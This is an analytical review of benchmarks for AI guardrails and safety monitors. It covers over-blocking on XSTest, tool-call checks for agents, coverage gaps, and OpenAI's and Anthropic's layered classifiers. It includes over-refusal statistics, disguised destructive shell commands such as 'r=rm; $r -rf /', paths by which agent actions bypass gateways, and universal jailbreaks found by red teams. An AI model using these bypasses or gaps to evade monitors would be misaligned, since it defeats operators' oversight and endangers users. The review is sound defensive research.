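Long prompts cause a different kind of failure. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined kNNGuard, a guardrail that needs no training. kNNGuard stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected example prompts, and it classifies each new prompt by a vote of the 13 most similar examples, with closer examples counting for more. It measures similarity using a language model's internal state at the prompt's last token and, separately, using a text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. It then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the more confident one.

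Ronchetti measured the area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages for content moderation with two language models:

| Method | Up to 256 tokens | More than 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states only | 0.742 | 0.554 |
| Both methods combined | 0.778 | 0.721 |

The internal states of long prompts differ systematically from those of short ones, and all the stored examples were short. The last token of a long prompt also summarises several thousand tokens, which dilutes any harmful passage. When Ronchetti added a separate set of long examples for long prompts, the combined score rose to 0.886, higher than the original score on short prompts. The change required no retraining and did not slow the check.

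The encoder held up better, at 0.785 on long prompts, even though it ignored everything after the first 256 tokens. Ronchetti found that the long harmful prompts in the test showed signs of harm throughout, so the opening was usually enough. The encoder would miss a single harmful instruction that an attacker put at the end of a long, harmless document. The test set contains too few such attacks to show how often the combined check would miss them.

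### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest is the usual test for over-blocking. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts. On these prompts, Nandwana and colleagues report scores of 94.9% for BingoGuard, 94.4% for WildGuard and 86.4% for their own model. Choi and colleagues report 92.9% for ExpGuard and 57.6% for OpenAI's moderation service, which is below the 61.5% that a program would get by flagging every prompt.

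F1 is a poor summary of such a test because it combines over-blocking with missed harm. A check that catches all 200 harmful prompts but wrongly flags 50 of the 250 harmless ones has an F1 of 88.9%, and so does a check that misses 40 harmful prompts and flags no harmless ones. A company that wants to measure over-blocking needs the false positive rate on the harmless prompts, which is 20% for the first check and 0% for the second.

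Zaratiana and colleagues tested guardrail classifiers on responses to XSTest prompts. PolyGuard, which had the best average on their prompt tests, scored only 63.4%, and GLiGuard scored 74.3%. The researchers attribute some of GLiGuard's false positives to words that suggest harm when read out of context. For example, it flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. A support agent that handles account recovery would receive messages like that every day.

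Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar pattern in guardrails on several commercial platforms. The most sensitive guardrails often flagged harmless queries, including many requests to review code. Code contains many terms that also appear in attacks, so a company with a coding agent should include ordinary code reviews in its tests.

XSTest is also less useful for testing classifiers that were trained on it. Li and colleagues added 450 XSTest examples to LPG's training data to discourage over-blocking. This may have helped, but a good XSTest score for LPG would now be weak evidence of how it treats harmless prompts outside its training data.

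### Speed and cost

GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. On one A100 graphics processor, it took 26 milliseconds to check a text of 64 tokens, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard is slower largely because it generates its verdict as text. ShieldGemma-27B, which outputs only yes or no, took 85 and 314 milliseconds at those lengths, despite being more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard-8B. GLiGuard was only about three to four times as fast as ShieldGemma.

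LPG was much faster than a model that reasons in text but took about three times as long as DynaGuard-4B, which averaged 0.23 seconds. Roblox Guard 1.0, on different hardware, took 0.87 seconds for a 790-token request.

In an agent pipeline with 20 blocking checks in sequence, GLiGuard would add about 0.6 seconds at 256 tokens per check. LPG would add 15 seconds at its average speed, and a model that reasons in text would add almost three minutes.

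A newer group of products, called decision models, promises fast, inexpensive classification. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, lists TypeSafe's Jev as the first, followed by products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Saha warns that many users keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Zaratiana and colleagues likewise kept GLiGuard's threshold for harm types at 0.5 on every test. This avoids tuning the threshold to each benchmark, but a company could probably get better results by tuning it on its own messages.

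*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev models with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and latency. Red Hat published the comparison on its developer site for business customers. It sells the platform on one side of the comparison, so buyers should measure both sides on their own traffic and hardware. Cost per check depends heavily on volume, because a company that runs its own classifier pays for the hardware even when few requests arrive.

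### From a test set to live traffic

Test sets usually contain far more harmful text than live traffic does, and this can reverse the ranking of two checks. For example, a check with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate can be more accurate on a test set than one with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, but less accurate on live traffic.

| Share of harmful texts | F1 of check A | F1 of check B |
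|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 92% | 89% |
| 0.1%, as in the earlier example of a million requests | 3.5% | 24% |

Check A scores higher than check B on the balanced test. In a million live requests, it would catch 100 more harmful ones but wrongly flag about 45,000 more permitted ones. The company could not learn this from a paper that reports only F1.

Even a separate false positive rate is uncertain if the test is small. A check that flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 1.2% on similar prompts, at 95% confidence. On a million ordinary requests, that rate would mean about 12,000 false alarms. The rate on ordinary requests would probably be lower, because XSTest's prompts are deliberately difficult, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

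Rankings are most reliable when one team has tested every classifier on the same texts with the same settings. Results for the same classifier can differ widely between papers. For ShieldGemma on WildGuard's test prompts, Nandwana and colleagues report 88.1%, while Choi and colleagues report 51.4%. That gap is larger than almost any difference between classifiers within one paper. Differences in the version, the threshold or the policy text could explain it.

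The support company could use published rankings to choose two or three candidates tested against policies similar to its own, then run them on its own messages. To show with 95% confidence that a check's false positive rate is below 0.1%, it would need to run the check on about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless messages and get no false alarms. It would need a separate set of violations to measure recall, because if 0.1% of its traffic were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only about three violations.

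## Tests of checks on agents' tool calls

A classifier that does well on labelled text can still miss a harmful tool call, because the wording of a call does not determine what it will do. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Running it on a folder of downloaded packages is routine, since a developer can download them again, but running it on the root of the file system is disastrous.

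Whether a tool call is acceptable depends as much on who authorised it as on what it acts on. A $40 refund is correct if the account holder asked for it and fraudulent if a neighbour did, but the billing agent's tool call would contain the same invoice number and amount in both cases. It also depends on the agent's earlier steps. An agent that reads a file of passwords, encodes it and posts the result to an outside server has leaked the passwords, but the last call may contain only what looks like a string of meaningless characters.

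### Coverage

A check can judge a call only if the software sends the call through it. *Coverage* is the share of actions that reach a check, whereas recall is usually measured on the actions that the check examines. For harmful actions, the two multiply:

share of harmful actions caught = coverage × recall on the covered actions

If a check examines 60% of harmful actions and flags 90% of the ones it examines, it catches 54% of all harmful actions. A better classifier could raise that to at most 60%.

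*guardscope* measures coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server, a direct network connection, a background process that outlives the call that started it, and a scheduled task. It compares eight designs, ranging from no control, through gateways and checks inside the agent's own software, to a control in the operating system's kernel.

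The researchers replayed the same 15 actions under each design without a language model, so that the agent's choices could not vary. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They compared the sensor's record with the control's own log to classify each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block.

A gateway combined with the agent software's own permission checks examined all seven tool calls among the 15 actions. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Together, the two setups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run that combination.

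A refund the billing agent issued through a shell script would therefore bypass the support company's gateway. Adding a second gateway would not help. According to the researchers' analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design outside the kernel.

The replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. The figure of seven out of 15 is not an estimate of coverage in practice, which depends on how often an agent uses each path. An action also counts as checked even if the control's verdict is wrong.

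### Judging commands with rules

Yang (2026) tests the verdicts of AgentTrust, which checks each tool call before it runs and returns allow, warn, block or review. AgentTrust first rewrites shell commands to expose disguised ones. For example, `r=rm; $r -rf /` stores the name of the delete command in a variable, and the rewritten version shows the command in full. AgentTrust then applies 170 rules to every version of the command and keeps the most severe verdict.

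The main test has 300 actions in six categories, including file operations, credential exposure and data theft. Many of the harmful and harmless actions differ only slightly from each other, so matching keywords is not enough to tell them apart. In the table, a harmful action counts as missed if the check allowed it or only gave a warning, and a permitted action counts as wrongly flagged if the check did anything other than allow it.

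| Check | Harmful actions missed | Permitted actions wrongly flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 0.05 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 3,558 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

NeMo's poor result probably reflects how the test used it. The same DeepSeek model wrongly flagged only 7.5% of permitted actions when given a plain prompt. Within NeMo, the model ran as an input rail, which NVIDIA designed for chat messages, rather than as a rail for tools.

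In the last row, DeepSeek checks every action that the rules do not block. This extra check caught six more of the 129 harmful actions and wrongly flagged nine more of the 133 permitted ones. Overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%, because accuracy counts every wrong verdict equally. A company whose agents can delete production data would probably still prefer to use both checks.

Yang also built a broader set of 630 actions, about 95 of them disguised. The rules alone missed 6.4% of the harmful actions in this set, and they missed 15.7% when the rewriting step was switched off. Another component looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. Switching it off made no difference, but both test sets present each action alone, so they could not be used to test this component.

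Fitting the rules to the tests raised the scores considerably. On the 300 actions, an early version with 22 rules got 44.3% of verdicts right, and the next version, with 68 rules, got 94.0%. Yang found missing rules when testing on the 630 actions, added them and kept the same actions in the test. Yang also assigned the correct verdicts. The comparison still has some use, but the figures do not show how the rules would handle commands nobody anticipated.

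### Execute, ask or refuse

Some actions can't be judged correctly without more information. A request to close "the most recent ticket" may match two tickets, and a payment may lack an amount. Blocking a legitimate request would be wrong, and so would guessing the missing details. *SAFETY SENTRY* assigns such cases to its middle option, asking a person. It does the same when the requester's authority is unclear, the effect is large and irreversible, or nobody has verified the current state of the system. It reserves refusal for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as destroying audit records.

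To build training and test cases, the researchers ran nine real applications, including a ticketing system, a health-records system and a password manager, and filled them with invented data. An agent carried out tasks in these applications with working tool calls. Two language models labelled each step as execute, ask or refuse. The researchers decided the label where the two differed, and reviewed the whole test set. Including cases adapted from five public benchmarks, they had 7,767 steps for training and 1,436 for testing.

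A third option also requires new error measures. The over-ask rate is the share of actions that should run without a question but for which the check asks one. The under-ask rate is the share that need a question but run without one. Refusal recall is the share of unacceptable actions that the check refuses.

| Measure | SAFETY SENTRY | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all three options | 91.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
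| Over-ask rate | 5.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Under-ask rate | 5.0% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Refusal recall | 92.7% | 82.1% | 52.0% |

Some of the unacceptable actions that SAFETY SENTRY failed to refuse may have gone to a person and others may have run, but refusal recall counts both as the same error.

The comparison also favours SAFETY SENTRY, because the researchers trained it on their own labels and gave the other models only a prompt. In a fairer test, on an email service kept out of the training data, SAFETY SENTRY's accuracy was 85.4%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of nine steps out of 198. Much of SAFETY SENTRY's larger lead in the table probably came from learning how these researchers label actions on these particular services.

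Operators can adjust how often the check asks. The model produces a probability for each option, *p*E for execute, *p*A for ask and *p*R for refuse. If refusal is the most probable, the check refuses, whatever the threshold. Otherwise it calculates:

*q* = *p*E / (*p*E + *p*A)

and executes the action only if *q* reaches the threshold. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, *q* is 0.60, so the check would ask at a threshold of 0.68 and execute at 0.50. The threshold that minimised the sum of the over-ask and under-ask rates was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for the ticketing system.

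Another test measured whether checks take account of the user's preferences. Each pair of cases had the same task, tool call and earlier steps, but one case included a note about the user's preferences that changed the correct answer. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while another might have approved routine ones in advance. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the notes to 56.5% with them, and SAFETY SENTRY's fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. In a separate test with contradictory or out-of-date notes, SAFETY SENTRY was 81.0% accurate.

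Permission prompts protect users only if they reject dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and, at one point in each session, saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's own classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline over a session is a reason to keep the over-ask rate low and not to count every question as a prevented mistake.

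### Choosing a policy, then classifying

AgentTrust applies one set of rules to every action, whereas Hu and colleagues' Jev-Guard first looks for the policy that fits the action. Its policies form a tree with 73 leaves under four branches: content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. A classifier with 2 billion parameters starts at the root, scores the description of each option and follows the best match until it reaches a leaf. The same classifier then receives the action again, with that leaf's policy and list of categories, and predicts whether the action is safe and which category applies.

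Jev-Guard correctly classified 93.72% of 7,033 cases as safe or unsafe. A model of the same size that writes out its verdict scored 93.36%, a difference within the margin of error, but took almost nine times as long. Jev-Guard took 58 ms per classification, which is the mean according to the paper's abstract but the median according to its results table. The cases come from public collections of material such as prompts, source code, phishing pages and legal texts. The 93.72% therefore mainly measures accuracy on labelled text, although the paper focuses on agents' actions.

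The 93.10% routing accuracy comes from a separate set of 1,000 cases. Almost half of these were compliance cases in which the calling software had already named the law or company policy. Routing accuracy was only 80.45% in cybersecurity, where the classifier had to choose between similar kinds of audit, and 61 of the 69 mistakes were in this category. In a smaller test, adding one more level to the tree reduced the number of cybersecurity cases routed correctly from 40 of 50 to 22.

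The full pipeline averaged 240 ms on 200 steps recorded from agent runs. Routing took 88 ms of this, classification 71 ms, and a separate permission decision 75 ms.

When Jev-Guard routes a case to the wrong leaf, the classifier applies the wrong policy and chooses from the wrong list of categories. To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues ran 128 cases twice, once with Jev-Guard's own routing and once with the correct leaf supplied. Among the 86 cases with a safety label, correct routing raised the number of correct safety verdicts only from 57 to 58. It improved the recorded reasons more. With Jev-Guard's own routing, 12 of the 128 results included a category outside the correct policy, and with the correct leaf none did.

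The break-even example for specialised checks assumed that correct routing greatly improves recall. Here correct routing barely mattered, because the classifier performed poorly even under the right policy. All 41 compliance cases reached the correct leaf, but only 18 received the right verdict. Giving the classifier all 73 policies at once raised the number of right verdicts to 68 of 86 and caught 39 of the 50 unsafe cases instead of 22. But it took 725 ms instead of 205 ms and nearly always added categories from the wrong policies.

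A routing mistake in Jev-Guard cannot directly block or release an action, because the permission decision does not depend on the leaf or the verdict. The researchers separated permission from classification so that, for instance, an investigator's agent can save a phishing email that the classifier has correctly labelled as harmful. The drawback is that tightening a policy in the tree changes what the system records but not what the agent may do.

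Hu and colleagues also tested the permission decision on an agent with simulated tools for office work, banking, travel and Slack. None of the 64 attacks fully achieved its goal with or without a guard, so the test gives no evidence of protection. The agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with a language model as judge. Jev-Guard's reviews took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for the judge's.

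### Real tool calls

Tests on real work are rarer, and the best-documented one also comes from the product's developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a classifier that decides for the user whether a coding agent's action may run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions planted in a file can influence it directly.

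On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

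This system's coverage is also limited, because edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Anthropic reasons that developers can review and reverse these edits. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, auto mode missed 81.0% of forbidden actions overall and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. The counts imply that 51 of the 142 forbidden actions never reached the classifier, so auto mode would have missed 36% even with a perfect one.

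### Does the position of a check matter?

To learn whether a check works better in one place than another, researchers would have to move it and change nothing else. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) comes fairly close to this. The study tested four models on 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. In one condition, a check on the model's text decided whether its tool calls could run. In another, the check examined each proposed call. The table shows how often a dangerous call ran.

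| Model | No check | Check on the text | Check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Average | 10.6% | 8.1% | 7.7% |

The averages for the two positions are too close to tell apart. Judging from the percentages, each model was tested on 250 dangerous scenarios, so the gap is four cases in 1,000. The false positive rates were also nearly equal, at 2.0% for the text and 2.2% for the tool call.

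The results for individual models differ more. Checking the tool call worked better than checking the text for three of them, but worse for Claude. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in its text, it usually makes no tool call, so its text is a good guide to what it will do. A company that changes the model behind its agents may therefore need to reconsider where its checks run.

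The check before tool calls reduced dangerous calls by 27% on its own, and by 33% in a fourth condition in which the agent also received the check's objections and could revise its plan. The paper's abstract attributes the 33% reduction to checks before tool calls. The researchers were testing their own product, and the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the check's position, because the two checks read different material.

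*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its check just before the final reply because checking every tool call would add substantial overhead. The check can read the whole run, including every tool call and result, and replace the reply if something is wrong. Like any output check, it runs too late to stop an action the agent has already taken, such as a refund.

*guardscope* replays the same actions under each placement, but it measures only whether a check ran. A more direct experiment would run one classifier with the same threshold at several points in the same pipeline and count the harmful actions it stopped and the ordinary tasks the agents completed.

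## Tests of complete safeguard systems at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of the tests so far examine one check at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic run several checks together on their most capable models, mainly to stop them from helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both have published results for the combined systems. These checks run on the provider's servers whenever an application calls the model. They therefore apply to the support company's billing agent even after a handoff, whatever checks the company has added.

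### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, describes the safeguards for three models: Sol, the most capable, Terra, a cheaper one, and Luna, the fastest. All three have a cascade of two checks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity:

1. A fast topical classifier decides whether the content concerns one of these subjects at all.
2. If it does, a safety reasoner, which is a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, decides which part of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the content falls under, if any. It blocks content in the high-risk parts.

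A harmless question about growing yeast can therefore reach the second tier, just as a question about a dangerous virus does. This does the user no harm because the first tier blocks nothing, but the amount of computation the system uses depends on how many people ask about biology and security, not on how many of them mean harm. The second tier uses a lot of computation. OpenAI lists time and computation among the limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard, and adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

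Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which, like probes, read the main model's internal values. Some of them work alongside an older topical classifier to help the first tier recognise the subject, and a flag from any of these classifiers sends the content to the second tier. Others detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When they do, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the stream or blocks the rest. This causes occasional pauses but avoids holding back every response until a check has finished. OpenAI applies this mechanism only to higher-risk uses.

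Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. They can run only after model routing, because they need the chosen model's activations. If the support company's router sent a request to Luna instead of Sol, the two tiers would still apply, but the activation classifiers would not.

The monitor is by design stricter than the main model's training. For example, it can block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, although a legitimate laboratory may need it. OpenAI offers looser settings to organisations it has vetted.

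### Recall on difficult cases

The card gives the recall of the whole cascade on prompts, on the model's generated text and overall. The last column shows what overall recall would be if the checks on prompts and the checks on generated text missed cases independently of each other.

| Subject | Prompt | Generation | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
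| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In cybersecurity, the check on prompts misses 25.1% of cases and the check on generated text misses 20.2%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 5% of cases, but both miss 19.4%. The formula for correlated misses gives a correlation of about 0.82, compared with 0.39 in biology. Adding the prompt check to the check on generated text raises recall by less than one percentage point in cybersecurity, but in biology it catches about half of the cases that the check on generated text misses.

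This interpretation assumes that the three figures for each subject come from the same conversations, which is unclear from the card. The overall figure is higher than both of the others, so it cannot be a simple average over separate sets of prompts and answers. But OpenAI could, for instance, have measured recall for prompts using only those that broke the policy themselves.

Some of the overlap could come from the first tier, because if the topical classifier fails to recognise what a conversation is about, the safety reasoner may examine neither the prompt nor the answer. The published figures cover both tiers together, so they do not show which tier missed the cases. For example, if the first tier caught 95% of the cybersecurity cases, the second would have caught about 85% of those it received.

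Biology safeguards may also have had more time to develop. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already used a two-tier biology monitor for GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. Cybersecurity requests are probably also harder to classify, because defenders and attackers often need the same code.

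OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult. It combines borderline cases from live traffic, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour too rare to appear in the traffic. Subject experts and OpenAI employees validated the examples. Recall would probably be higher on blatant requests, which careful attackers avoid.

OpenAI does not report a false positive rate with these figures, so readers cannot tell how many harmless requests the monitor blocks to achieve this recall. The card is a public summary of an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers, but an overall false positive rate would be of little use to attackers.

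According to the card, Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Better recall cannot explain most of that increase. If the policy and traffic had stayed the same, a tenfold rise in recall to 80.6% would mean the previous system caught only 8%, yet OpenAI found the safety reasoner's performance comparable to GPT-5.5's. A broader definition of what to block is a more likely explanation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can create friction for harmless users.

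### What red teams can measure

OpenAI argues that a single missed response matters less than these figures suggest, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each harmful step had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, three in a row would all get through less than 1% of the time. But an attacker who finds an approach that works will use it again. Both companies therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get many prohibited requests past the safeguards without being redesigned for each one.

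OpenAI and Anthropic test their complete safeguard systems by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming takes more work than replaying a fixed set of old attacks, but it lets the attackers adapt to the defence by studying a refusal and trying something else.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none. OpenAI had already studied this attack when it strengthened the safeguards, so the result is a poor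 guide to how well they would stop a new one.

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a type that had worked against Anthropic's 2025 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A useful red-team measure must therefore account for the quality of the answers as well as whether the model answers.

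The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, and often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the ones the institute reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact policy, and they saw the classifiers' labels in real time. An outsider would have none of this access and would probably need longer. Still, the institute's results are better evidence about new attacks than the 0% on CyberGym, because its testers could adapt their attacks.

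### Newer figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, covers the first model that the company places at its highest level of cybersecurity capability. Astra keeps the two-tier monitor and the activation classifiers. The card also includes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that measures both kinds of error:

| System | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
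|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra refused 16.7 more of every 100 harmful requests and 3.7 more of every 100 benign ones. If benign requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about 4.5 to 1, as they almost certainly do among real biology questions, the change adds more mistaken refusals than correct ones. It could still be worthwhile, because answering one harmful request about a pathogen can do far more damage than refusing a student's benign question.

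SecureBio counts a response as a refusal if a block stops it or if the model avoids giving a substantive answer. Its figures measure the main model and the checks together, so they are not comparable with the 94.8% for the GPT-5.6 monitor. The proportion of harmful requests that got some substantive answer overstates the danger, because such answers vary a lot in risk, as SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol.

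In tests of the main model alone, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI explains in the system card that attacking programs had written these prompts to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models were expected. The gap is even larger in biology, where Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Astra's own scores are more convincing than the size of the improvement, because half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

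Four private red-team companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much prohibited behaviour an attack unlocks and how far it degrades the model's ability. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them.

Astra also has a monitor for actions that go beyond what the user asked, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. It reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

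The monitor's coverage depends on which interface a developer uses. OpenAI does not apply it to Astra in the Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses API, when requests have no persistent link to earlier ones, the monitor can examine each request but can't connect them into a complete run or pause the conversation automatically. The support company could therefore lose much of this protection through a technical choice unrelated to safety.

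GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released later in September, have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The July recall figures are therefore still relevant to them, although OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model. OpenAI updates its models often, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists documents for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

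Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's response with another. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on written rules (a "constitution") about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of live requests, which made it less practical to deploy.

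Separate input and output classifiers can also miss a response that looks harmless by itself but is harmful when read with the request. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the response in batches, alongside the prompt, as the model writes it. The existing input classifier could do this job without special training. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair because a larger model now had to read the responses.

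To reduce compute, the researchers first built a cascade of two exchange classifiers, a small one that checks all traffic and a larger one that checks suspicious cases. In the final version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations.

At each token *t*, the probe combines the activations from all the model's layers, written *ψ*t, into one score:

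*z*t = *W* · *ψ*t + *b*

The probe learns a list of weights, *W*, and a constant, *b*, during training. A positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than not. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in live operation.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to make a judgement at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling them harmless. The researchers instead weight the error at each token by

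*w*t = e^*s*t / Σ e^*s*

where *s*t is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would receive 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

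Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, almost as few as against a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, but this matters less in a first stage that only escalates what it flags.

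The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone, and better than two separate classifiers. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. This is further evidence that a second check should work differently from the first, as Yang found with fixed rules and language-model judges.

In the final system, the probe escalates an exchange if its score exceeds a threshold. The Haiku classifier then produces its own score, and the system combines the two:

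final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The final decision therefore depends on both stages, whereas in an ordinary cascade it would depend on the second stage alone. Suppose the system flags final scores above 0 and the classifier gives an exchange −3, which means probably harmless. If the probe's score is 2, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange continues. If the probe's score is 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system flags the exchange despite the classifier's low score.

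On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

### Four versions compared

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version of the system. The testers had to find a method that drew detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it draws answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Language models graded the answers against a list of key points for each question.

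| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

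The reduction in computation is credible. The final system uses about an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, but it refuses slightly more traffic than either.

The evidence on security is weaker. The newer system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The older system had 13 in 695,000, which gives an interval of about 0.010 to 0.032. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least as favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time.

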